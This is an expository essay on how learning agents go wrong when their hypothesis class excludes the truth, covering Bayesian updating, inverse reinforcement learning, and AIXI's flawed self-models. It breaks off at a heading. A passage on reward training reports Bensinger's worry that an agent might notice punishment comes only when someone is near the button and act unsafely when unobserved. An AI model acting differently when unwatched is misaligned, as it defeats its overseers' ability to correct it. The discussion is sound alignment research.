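# Wrong self-models and wrong human models in learning agents

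## Learning agents, hypothesis classes and models of humans

A learning agent takes in observations, uses them to estimate how its surroundings work, and chooses actions based on those estimates. Its designers, knowingly or not, fix the range of possibilities it can consider, called its hypothesis class, when they choose its mathematical form. The agent cannot reach a conclusion outside that range, however much experience it gains. This limit is most serious when the agent models itself or the people whose wishes it is supposed to serve, because both are hard to describe simply. Theorists have studied agents' models of themselves largely through AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They have studied agents' models of people through methods that infer what a person values from what the person does.

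### Updating on evidence

The set of models a learner can consider is its hypothesis class. Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair or that it lands heads 80% of the time. Before the first toss, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability, say one half. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. The probability of that result under a given hypothesis is the likelihood, which is 0.5³ = 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.8³ = 0.512 for the biased one. The learner then uses Bayes' theorem, multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the products so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities, about 80% for the biased coin and 20% for the fair one, and they become the priors for the next toss. When we say a learner "believes" something, we mean that it gives it a high posterior probability.

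A hypothesis that starts with a tiny prior can still become the most probable one. If the biased coin had started at one in a million, thirty heads in a row would have been enough. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The learner also can't come to believe a hypothesis that is missing from its class. Suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. After a thousand tosses, this learner would be almost certain that the coin is fair and would still give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, even though the pattern makes the result easy to predict.

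A learning problem is realizable when the process that generates the data belongs to the hypothesis class and has a prior probability above zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to describing agents that are parts of their own world, notes that game theorists describe the same property by saying that the prior has a grain of truth. A hypothesis class that does not contain the true process is mis-specified. The two-hypothesis class is mis-specified for the trick coin, but this can't be detected from the arithmetic of updating, because the posterior still adds up to one and becomes more concentrated with every toss.

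### From beliefs to actions

An agent has to act as well as predict. The standard formal setting for this is the Markov decision process, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes in full. It has states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. A reward function scores each step with a number and formally represents what the agent values. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. The agent's policy assigns to every state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

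An agent that does not know how its environment works can average over its posterior. Suppose the agent with the coin bets one unit on the fourth toss. Its probability of heads is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5, or about 0.74. A bet on heads therefore has an expected reward of about +0.48 and a bet on tails about −0.48, so the agent bets on heads. It doesn't have to decide which coin it has, because both hypotheses contribute to each action's score in proportion to their posterior weight.

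AIXI is this scheme taken to its extreme. Its hypotheses are computer programs, each of which simulates an environment that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The class covers every computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this includes worlds whose rules change over time and worlds that contain other computable intelligences. Shorter programs get more prior weight. A program's weight can be pictured as the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each binary digit, which is about one in a thousand for a particular ten-digit program and one in a million for a twenty-digit one. After each observation, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it well, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the programs by their current weight. It needs no separate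 instruction to explore, because the expected total reward of an action already includes the later rewards from what the agent learns by taking it.

Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. No computer could run AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical upper limit. Because AIXI is incomputable and its hypothesis class contains only computable environments, the class excludes any world that has AIXI as a working part. This is a limitation because, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Bayesian agents of this sort typically function well only if the true environment is in their class.

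### The agent's place in its own picture

An agent's self-model is its beliefs about how its own actions come about and what they affect. *Embedded Agency* uses two characters to show why self-models are difficult. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Because he is outside the game, he never has to think about what he is made of. AIXI is in the same position. It sends out actions through one channel and receives observations and rewards through another, but it is not part of its environment. Emmy acts in the real world. She is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she is trying to predict and events in that world can alter her brain.

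Any real robot or program will be in Emmy's position. It will also be too small to hold a fully detailed model of its world, because that model would have to include the agent itself in full detail, and that part alone would be as large as the whole agent, leaving no room for the rest of the world. An embedded agent therefore cannot, in any straightforward way, hold the exact truth about its world as one of its hypotheses. It can hold simplified models of itself, but some of these will be wrong in ways that affect what it does.

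### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* follows a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell in defining the problem as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of the environment. Researchers want such a method because good reward functions for complex tasks are hard to write by hand. Russell has also proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans think this approach is promising but stress that it is delicate because a person's values are a latent variable, meaning that they are part of the model but are never observed directly in the data.

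The human model connects the latent variable to the data. It is the assumed link between a person's values and what the person does or says, and Skalse and Abate call it the behavioural model. The simplest human model assumes perfect rationality. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out to extract a reward function from behaviour they assumed was optimal. But people make mistakes, and a learner that assumes they don't will interpret each mistake as a preference.

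The usual repair is to make the person noisily rational. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter β:

P(choose a) = exp(β · R(a)) / [the sum of exp(β · R(b)) over all available options b]

Suppose a drinks machine offers coffee, worth 1 to a customer, and tea, worth 0. With β = 1, the probability that she takes coffee is e / (e + 1), or 73%. With β = 2 it is 88%, and with β = 5 it is over 99%. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes coffee approaches 1. For behaviour over many steps, the value in the formula is the expected total reward from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards.

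The learner can use the formula as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem to infer a person's reward function from their choices. Suppose the learner considers two reward functions, one that values coffee above tea by 1 and one that values tea above coffee by 1, with equal priors and β = 1. After seeing the person choose coffee once, the learner assigns 73% probability to the first reward function. After three coffee choices in a row, it assigns 95%.

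Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of behaviour can be modelled this way. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, which is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward. To make this inference, the learner must know which options the person was choosing among, so the set of options is part of the human model, as β is. When nobody lists the options, the learner has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk that it guesses wrong.

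Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by deriving it as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for someone who settles for options that are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. The wider the margin, the lower the β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges the model's practical and theoretical attractions but argues for alternatives, and notes that it is only one of several plausible accounts of noisy choice. A further objection is that a Boltzmann-rational person's errors are random and become rarer as more is at stake, so the formula does not fit, for any β, someone who errs reliably in one direction however high the stakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training language models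 on people's judgements of their answers.

### Three faults that look alike

When a learner ends up with a wrong or vague idea of someone's values, it may have too little data, the wrong kind of data to settle the question, or a hypothesis class that doesn't contain the truth. These causes can be hard to tell apart from the outside, and they need different fixes.

A shortage of data is a mild problem. After seeing the customer choose coffee once, the learner above still assigns a 27% probability to her preferring tea. If she does prefer tea, observing her choices at the machine on more mornings will correct its estimate.

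A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and many quantities in IRL are not. In the formula, β and the rewards occur only as a product. A customer with β = 1 who values coffee 2 units above tea takes coffee 88% of the time, and so does a customer with β = 2 who values it 1 unit above tea. No number of observed choices between the two drinks would distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers who want to estimate β therefore need a calibration reward function, which means some choices whose rewards they already know.

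The gap remains even when β is known. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch ruled out estimation error by assuming that the learner knows both the environment and the policy perfectly. The policy is noisily optimal and close in form to the Boltzmann one. They then counted how much of the reward function was left undetermined. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 10 remain free. This happens because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the policy shows only the combined effect. However, Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can usually recover the rewards, up to an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour, if it sees policies for the same reward function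 under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

This kind of ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate found that under each of the standard human models, the remaining candidate reward functions do equally well in the environment where the learner learned them, but not necessarily in a new one.

A learner with a mis-specified hypothesis class can also predict a person's behaviour well while being wrong about her preferences. Suppose the coffee button is on the left, and a customer who prefers tea presses the left-hand button out of habit four mornings in five. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and has a hypothesis for every possible difference in reward. It will settle on the hypothesis that she chooses coffee 80% of the time because its reward is about 1.4 higher than tea's. Its predictions at this machine are then as good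 as they could be, and its confidence grows every morning, even though she prefers tea.

Adding a habit hypothesis to the class would mean that the class includes the true explanation. But while coffee stays on the left, habit and taste explain the record equally well, so the problem would change from misspecified to unidentifiable. Swapping the buttons would let the agent tell the two explanations apart after enough mornings.

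Human models are harder to repair outside toy examples. As Skalse and Abate observe, a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so some mis-specification will always remain. The mis-specification may not matter for a learner that only has to imitate a skilled driver, since a false reward function that yields good driving is good enough. But it matters a great deal for a learner that has to act on what people want in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

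What might a learning agent wrongly believe about itself when none of the hypotheses in its class describe it as part of the world? And what might it wrongly believe about people when it has to infer their values using a model of humans that is certain to be wrong somewhere?

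## What a learner concludes when the truth is outside its hypothesis class

Both questions depend on what Bayesian updating does when every available hypothesis is false. The hypothesis that predicts the data best gains probability relative to the others, and with enough data the learner usually becomes almost certain of it.

### Settling on the least wrong model

"Least wrong" has an exact meaning here. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the true distribution q to a model p is the average log-probability per observation that a learner loses by predicting with p instead of q:

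KL(q‖p) = the sum over outcomes x of q(x) · ln[q(x) / p(x)]

It is zero when the model matches the truth and positive otherwise. Now compare two models, A and B, on independent observations drawn from q. Each observation x multiplies the odds of A against B by p_A(x) / p_B(x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + the sum over observations of ln[p_A(x) / p_B(x)]

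By the law of large numbers, the average term in that sum approaches its expected value under q. This expected value equals KL(q‖p_B) − KL(q‖p_A), because the parts that involve only q cancel. After n observations the odds are therefore roughly

prior odds × exp(n · [KL(q‖p_B) − KL(q‖p_A)])

If model A is even slightly closer to the truth than model B, the odds in favour of A grow exponentially with the number of observations, n. The prior contributes only a constant factor. This result holds even if neither model is true.

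Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's class contains only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.087 for the first and 0.223 for the second. Each head multiplies the odds for the 30% hypothesis by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 1.3125. If the learner starts with even odds, then after 50 heads in 100 tosses it favors the 30% hypothesis by 1.3125⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1. It now gives heads a 30% chance on the next toss. An agent with these beliefs would expect to gain an average of 0.4 units from each one-unit bet on tails at even money, but on average it would break even. If the class had also included the fair coin, the same tosses would have favored that hypothesis over the 30% one by about 6,000 to 1.

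The general result goes back to Robert Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) restates the result as convergence of the posterior to the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, if that value is unique. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to classes with infinitely many parameters. Their theorem mainly requires that the prior put enough weight close to the best model and that the class not be too complex, as measured by how many sets it takes to cover the alternatives.

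The exponential formula describes the trend in the odds, and the actual odds vary randomly around it. *Likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) separates the log odds into a trend that grows in proportion to n, a random part that grows with the square root of n, and a bounded part due to fitting each model's parameters. For the coin, the trend after 100 tosses is 13.6 and the typical random deviation is about 11, so the learner will favour the 80% hypothesis in about one in ten sequences of 100 tosses (those with 57 or more heads). After 1,000 tosses the chance of this is below one in ten thousand. If the coin landed heads 30% of the time, the chance would already be below one in a million after 100 tosses. A learner whose class excludes the truth can therefore take much longer to find its best hypothesis than one whose class includes it.

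When two models are equally far from the truth, the log odds between them have no trend and vary only at random. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a fair coin and a class that contains only 20% and 80%. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, 55 heads give odds of about a million to 1 for the 80% hypothesis, and 45 heads give the same odds for the 20% hypothesis. Over a third of sequences of 100 tosses give odds at least this extreme in either direction. The learner's confidence doesn't indicate which hypothesis is better, because both are equally far from the truth. Berk had already noted that the asymptotic carrier can contain several points and that the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them.

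### When the posterior does not settle

When the truth is outside its hypothesis class, a Bayesian learner does not always settle on the KL-closest model, though many statisticians came to assume that it does. In the 2017 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen call the general claim "folk wisdom" and describe a simple experiment in which it fails.

A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y was pure noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The learner's hypothesis class contained polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, each with normally distributed noise of the same size at every x. The class was misspecified only because the real noise was absent at x = 0 and present elsewhere. It contained the true curve, the flat line y = 0, which was also the model in the class closest to the true distribution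 in KL divergence and had a substantial share of the prior.

As data accumulated, the posterior moved most of its weight to increasingly complicated curves far from the flat line. In the main experiments, which used up to 50 separate input variables instead of powers of x, the average squared error was roughly three times that of the best model in the class up to about 100 data points. The learner eventually recovered, but much later than a learner with a correct class would have, and recovery took even longer with 100 variables instead of 50. When the noise was equal everywhere, the extra variables did no harm.

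This can happen only if some mixture of models in the class is closer to the truth than the best single model. In the experiment, the posterior spread its weight over many wiggly curves. Their average prediction of y was confident at x = 0 and vague elsewhere, which matches the real pattern of noise better than any single model in the class can. So the learner's probability forecasts scored well, even though the curves behind them were wrong and gave poor estimates of y. After about 90 points, the probability of scoring that well was below one in ten trillion under the learner's own assumptions.

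The condition is necessary for this failure but not sufficient. The class with the 30% and 80% coins meets it, since a 60:40 mixture of the two gives heads a 50% chance, yet the posterior still settles on 30% because, with only two hypotheses, the worse one can't stay ahead by chance for long. In a large class there are so many bad models that one or another of them is often ahead by chance. A class that contains every mixture of its members avoids the failure, but for ordinary regression it would have to allow any mixture of normal distributions at every x, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

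Grünwald and van Ommen ran finite experiments and say they did not prove that the posterior would never settle. They point to an earlier proof by Grünwald and John Langford for a related but more artificial classification problem. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, also give examples in which the usual requirement of enough prior weight near the best model is not sufficient. In the realizable case, by contrast, statisticians know of only one example in which a Bayesian learner fails to recover the true density when the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, as measured by KL divergence. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, argue that such a failure requires a prior built with precise knowledge of the distribution the learner is trying to find.

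Grünwald and van Ommen's repair makes the learner update more slowly by raising each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, the odds of 800,000 to 1 in the coin example would become about 900 to 1. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, picks the rate at which single models drawn from the posterior, rather than the mixture of all of them, best predict the next data point. In the polynomial experiment it chose a rate of about 0.4 and performed well. Across their experiments, it did much better than standard updating when the class was wrong and hardly worse when the class was right. They acknowledge in the supplementary material to the 2017 paper that the repair cannot fix some problems of mis-specification. It also only restores the behaviour that Berk described, in which the learner ends up with the best model in a class that excludes the truth. That model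 can still be badly wrong about whatever the designers wanted to know.

### Good predictions and wrong latent variables

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay written with AI safety in mind, Steinhardt explains why the best predictor can still be wrong in this way. Training rewards a model for matching what the learner observes, but people sometimes want to use the model to infer a latent variable, such as the effect of an untried policy or the value function behind an expert's driving. If the class contains the truth, the best predictor also recovers the latent variable under some technical conditions. That guarantee no longer holds when the truth is outside the class, as with the tea drinker who pressed the coffee button out of habit.

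His example is a model of which drinks people buy. The learner sees the purchases and facts about each drink, such as its price, and tries to infer the buyer's utility function, which is the latent variable. Buyers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature.

Steinhardt lists three things that could then happen, probably in some combination. The learner may attribute the effect of temperature to something that varies with it. If the data show who was wearing sunglasses, it may conclude that people in sunglasses like cold drinks, and its predictions will be accurate until something breaks the correlation, such as a shop giving away sunglasses in January. It may also become more uncertain about everyone's utilities to cover variation it can't explain. Or it may move the utilities closer together, so that ordinary noise accounts for the varying choices.

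The last effect can be calculated with the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a customer with β = 1 values a cold drink 2 units more than a hot one on warm days and 2 units less on cool days, and half the days are warm. She takes the cold drink on 88% of warm days and 12% of cool ones, an average of 50%. A learner with no record of temperature concludes that she is indifferent. Its 50% forecast is the best it can make for a random day with the data it has. But she has a preference every day, and in a heatwave the forecast would be far too low.

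Steinhardt argues that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one. The fitting procedure only requires the variable to help predict purchases, so it may not even approximate her utility function, and her preferences may not take that form at all. Economists often avoid the problem by dropping the latent variable and predicting purchases directly from the observed facts. This is enough to forecast purchases under unchanged conditions, but not to make decisions about new ones. Steinhardt mentions the design of timber auctions, where the seller has to know what bidders value in order to predict how they would bid under different rules.

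A learner with the wrong hypothesis class can still estimate some quantities correctly. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can recover the true curve relating y to x. Whether a learner infers a latent variable correctly depends on which part of the model is wrong and how the variable is connected to that part.

### A line through a parabola

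Steinhardt's simplest illustration is a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve. If the data follow y = x² with no noise, the learner chooses the slope and intercept that minimise the average squared error. The best line is y = x − 1/6 when the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, and y = 5x − 37/6 when they are spread evenly between x = 2 and x = 3. Each slope is that of the line joining the ends of the curve, which is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1 on the first range and (9 − 4)/(3 − 2) = 5 on the second.

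Each line fits well over the range it was fitted on, with no error greater than 1/6, but fails outside that range. At x = 3 the first line gives about 2.8 when the true value is 9, and at x = 0 the second gives about −6.2 when the true value is 0. Neither slope is the correct one, because the curve has no single slope, and each fitted slope depends as much on where the data lie as on the curve.

This differs from overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample. An overfitted model changes when the learner draws a new sample from the same source, and a larger sample reduces the problem. Here the line has only two adjustable numbers, and the data contain no noise. Every large sample spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives a slope very close to 1. A million more points would make the slope estimate more precise and the learner more confident in it, but would not improve its predictions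 at x = 3.

The essay's margarine example separates the two faults less cleanly. Steinhardt mentions that margarine consumption correlates well with the divorce rate, but a commenter objected that this correlation is a coincidence, which makes relying on it ordinary overfitting. Another commenter suggested that the underlying fault is in the data, which can be plentiful but not varied enough to reveal the latent variable. More varied data do make the misfit much easier to notice. With points spread evenly from 0 to 3, the best line has a slope of 3 and misses by as much as 1.5. But no line fits well over that range, so the learner would need to consider curves, and a third commenter replied that a capable learner would do so.

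### Steinhardt's counterfactual standard

If a mis-specified model has no true parameter value, we need another standard for judging which values are good. Steinhardt proposes that a value is good if it predicts well across a wide variety of situations that could have arisen, including ones that someone brings about deliberately. He calls this counterfactual reasoning. By this standard, the model of drink purchases would have to predict what people buy in a heatwave, after a price rise, and in a shop that gives away sunglasses. The model that treats the customer as indifferent would fail the first of these tests. Both lines through the parabola would fail if tested over the whole range from 0 to 3.

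The standard requires the latent variable to match reality only in respects that would change what someone could measure in one of the situations considered. For example, a model of a person has to get right any feature of her utility function that would lead her to act differently in a circumstance the tests include. It can be wrong about features that would never affect anything she does.

The main difficulty is that the learner usually has no data from these other situations. Steinhardt acknowledges that it is "less clear how to actually train models" to meet the standard, but he defends it as a definition of the goal. One commenter doubted that counterfactuals offer any way around mis-specification, since estimating what would happen in an unobserved situation also requires a well-specified model. That objection is sound for training, but people can still use the standard as a test wherever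 they can create the situation, for example by swapping the buttons on a drinks machine or changing a price. Steinhardt says the Turing test also allows this kind of test, because a judge can ask the machine about any hypothetical circumstance. For situations that nobody can set up in advance, the learner has to extrapolate with the hypothesis class it already has.

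## How AIXI can adopt a wrong model of itself

An agent has to extrapolate in this way every time it acts. To choose an action, it has to predict the results of every option, but it observes only the results of the one it takes. Experience therefore doesn't test the part of its self-model that describes what its actions control. Theorists have described two opposite errors that AIXI could make. It could come to believe that its actions control almost nothing, or it could remain sure of its control whatever happens to its hardware.

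### AIXI's action formula

At each step t, AIXI takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write out its rule for choosing actions. Slightly simplified, the next action is the a_t with the highest value of

Σ(e_t) max(a_t+1) Σ(e_t+1) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_t + … + r_m] · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

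where m is the last step the agent plans for and

ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that returns e_1…e_m when it receives a_1…a_m

Each Σ sums over the percepts the agent might receive at a step, weighted by ξ. Each max picks the best action at a later step, given the percepts received by then. Using a max at every later step assumes that the agent will still be choosing actions by this rule.

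Suppose an agent has pressed the left of two buttons ten times and received a reward of 1 each time. At least three programs fit this record. They all give 1 for the left button, but for the right button one gives 0, another gives 3, and the third gives 1. An agent that believed the right button gives 0 would keep pressing left, one that believed it gives 3 would switch, and one that believed it gives 1 would have no preference. More presses of the left button won't change the relative weights of these programs, because they all predict the same reward for it.

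AIXI averages over all of them. Its preference for action a over action b comes down to

the sum over programs of: weight × (reward after a − reward after b)

A program that returns the same rewards whatever the agent does adds zero to this sum, even if it has nearly all the weight.

### Christiano's three models

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses this property to argue that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably come to doubt that its decisions affect anything, and would then behave erratically. He imagines the agent running on a computer inside an indestructible box. One wire, W1, carries signals into the box, and another, W2, carries signals out. The surrounding universe follows laws simple enough for the agent to infer. Christiano first supposes that the agent can find and weigh every program, as exact AIXI would.

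Under his Model 1, the agent's outputs set the voltage on W2, and everything else follows physical law. Under Model 2, the program ignores the agent's outputs and simulates the physics of the whole universe. The agent is a computer in that universe, so the physics already puts the right voltages on W2. Both models read the agent's next input off W1, and both always predict it correctly. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent output something other than what its hardware computes.

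Model 2 is shorter because it needs no instructions for feeding the agent's outputs into the right wire at the right times. Christiano assumes that these instructions take about 10,000 bits, which he thinks is optimistic. Under AIXI's prior, a model that is 10,000 bits shorter is 2^10,000 times as likely, so the agent would be almost certain of Model 2.

That alone would do no harm. Model 2 doesn't affect any comparison between actions, so if Model 1 were the only other candidate, the agent would behave as though it believed Model 1. Christiano's last premise is that many other candidates exist. His Model 3 is the same as Model 2, except that if the agent ever outputs a particular string of 19 binary digits, its next input includes a large reward. The example is deliberately silly, but describing a short string and an exception takes far fewer than 10,000 bits, so Model 3 also has vastly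 more weight than Model 1. The agent outputs the string, gets no reward, and moves on to a Model 4 with a different string. Christiano doesn't expect exactly this behaviour, since other models would influence the agent in more complicated ways, but he expects something just as arbitrary.

A toy case with much smaller gaps works the same way. The "reward at stake" is how much the agent would gain, if the model were true, by taking the action that is best according to the model.

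| Model | Effect of the agent's outputs | Weight | Reward at stake | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | They set the voltage on W2 | 2^−20 | 10 | 0.0000095 |
| Model 2 | None | 2^−5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | None, except that the magic string brings a reward | 2^−12 | 1 | 0.00024 |

Model 2 has over 99% of the total weight but doesn't affect any choice. Model 3 counts 25.6 times as much as Model 1 in the agent's decision, so an agent that can't follow both will output the magic string. Model 1 would determine the choice only if it had more than 256 units of reward at stake. When the string fails, the agent rules out Model 3, and in this tiny class it then behaves sensibly. In AIXI's full class, however, a gap of thousands of bits allows far more strange models than the agent could ever test.

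### Testing the premises

The figure of 10,000 bits is an assumption. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Model 2 also has to locate W1, and that once a program has found W1, finding W2 may take little extra description. Christiano agreed that it would take substantially fewer extra bits, but thought the number would still be large enough. His argument holds only if that number is larger than the number of bits needed to describe something like a magic string. This is plausible for a wire somewhere in a whole universe, but nobody has written either program and measured it.

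Another commenter objected that AIXI's standard definition treats actions as input, which programs can use without having to generate it. If a station repeats the agent's outputs back to it, a program that copies those outputs can be very short, while one that ignores them has to generate the same sequence some other way and will be long if the outputs are complicated. Christiano answered that the physics of the universe includes the agent, so a program that simulates the physics generates the agent's outputs without having to be any longer.

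That answer works only if some program can reproduce the agent's behaviour. AIXI is incomputable, so no program can do this in general for the exact agent, and the objection succeeds in that case. Christiano's argument therefore applies to approximations, whose outputs come from ordinary physics.

Another reply was that strange models cancel in pairs. For every model in which a string adds some reward, there is another in which the same string subtracts the same amount. If the two models are equally long, they have equal weight and the agent has no reason to try the string. The essay had already compared this hope to discussions of Pascal's wager and called such cancellation "outlandishly unlikely". Nothing in AIXI's definition makes the two models equally long. If the subtracting model in the toy case were one bit longer than Model 3, half of Model 3's influence would remain, which would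 still be 12.8 times the influence of Model 1.

### Whether an approximation would escape

Christiano suggests that an approximation might still settle on Model 1, because the agent is inside the universe and can't simulate all of it, so it can never confirm that Model 2 gets every bit on W2 right. It can easily check Model 1, which sets W2 to outputs that the agent already knows. If the agent treated each bit it couldn't check as a coin toss, each one would halve the probability of Model 2, and 10,000 of them would cancel Model 2's whole advantage.

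He doubts this would save the agent, and thinks it is fragile to rely on an AI failing to realise something. A sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics produces all of its outputs exactly, instead of treating each unchecked bit as a separate coincidence. Even a probability of one in a thousand would give Model 2 a one-time penalty of only about 10 bits. The agent might also observe its own hardware. If it saw the circuits that set the voltage on W2, it would gain little by adding a separate rule that its outputs control the wire. And it might use the fact that an algorithm produces its outputs as a shortcut in its own calculations, which would give it another way to arrive at Model 2.

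These are good reasons to think that a capable agent would learn that physics produces its behaviour. Whether it would then act erratically depends on how its approximation handles the strange models. An agent whose approximation left out magic strings, or discarded whole families of them after a few failures, could be nearly certain of Model 2 and still act sensibly. Christiano's argument establishes that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about control, but it gives weaker support to his forecast that erratic behaviour is likely.

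### The anvil problem

An agent that did accept Model 1 would make the opposite error of believing that its outputs reach W2 by a route that nothing in the physical world can interrupt. It might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind and body, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. In the formula, this assumption appears as the max at every later step, including the steps after the anvil lands.

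In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that more information about its hardware would not correct AIXI's model of itself. Even if a scanner read AIXI's transistors and fed the results to its input channel, and AIXI learned to predict those results perfectly, it would still calculate as if its future choices would come from its formula and intact memories. Bensinger also argues that AIXI would never strongly expect to die, because it has only ever received percepts, and a program that produces the same percepts and then stops for good is longer than one that continues.

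AIXI's class is less restrictive than this suggests. One commenter on the dialogue noted that the class contains programs that ignore the agent's outputs after some event and pass control to a subroutine. AIXI can therefore represent a world in which its outputs stop working once an anvil falls. It can also represent an end to its percepts. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that the probabilities AIXI uses need not add up to one. If AIXI gives one possible next percept 50% and the only other one 40%, they interpret the missing 10% as its estimate of the probability that it is about to die. In another comment on the dialogue, Wyeth adds that some programs loop forever without producing more output, and that such a program can sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

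AIXI can therefore predict many of the anvil's consequences, but it can't represent their cause, which is that its choices depend on a computer. In practice, it may not give those predictions enough weight before it has seen an anvil fall on itself. Bensinger concedes that hypotheses making these predictions exist but doubts that they have a reasonable prior probability.

### Teaching the agent by reward

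Hutter has suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a reward button when it does the right thing. The agent would lose a little reward as it lifted the anvil or approached a cliff, and would learn to keep away. According to Wyeth's comment on the dialogue, Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice. He thinks AIXI would see its own body through its camera, as a person sees their hand while writing, and would use what it saw to model its hardware. The model might leave out only the part that produces and stores its actions.

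Bensinger has three objections to training by reward. The agent would learn only what its trainers consider dangerous, so it would have no protection from threats they failed to foresee. It would also have experienced only small, temporary losses, and might test the hypothesis that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. And it would notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so it might walk over the edge when nobody is watching.

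Some readers thought these objections applied equally to people. One commented that his children would have been killed or maimed long ago without their parents' precautions. Bensinger replied that the important question is whether AIXI ever outgrows the need for supervision, as children do. Another commenter imagined an AIXI spread over machines in several cities. Whenever one machine broke, it would lose its view of that city and its ability to act there, and it could generalise from these partial losses to the loss of every machine. This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI could learn nothing about its own destruction, but it only works if the agent has accidents and survives them.

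AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Nate Soares devised two games that no amount of training would let it win. In one, the Precommitment game, a robot can trade cargo worth $1 for cargo worth $100, but the other player will trade only if the robot first rewrites part of its own program into a simple form that guarantees the exchange. AIXItl can't rewrite its program because it chooses only what goes into its output register.

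In the HeatingUp game, the opponent measures the robot's temperature instead of inspecting its code. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 units. The robot can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative opponent, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which produces heat. If the robot heats up, the opponent defects and each player gets 1. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every move, so it always heats up and gets 1, even when it doesn't intend to exploit anyone. A commenter replied that if a robot always ran hot but usually cooperated, its temperature would be useless as a signal, and a flexible opponent might then start to cooperate, though one committed to its rule would not. In both games, the agent affects the world in a way that is not included as an action in its formula.

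### Wyeth's off-policy version

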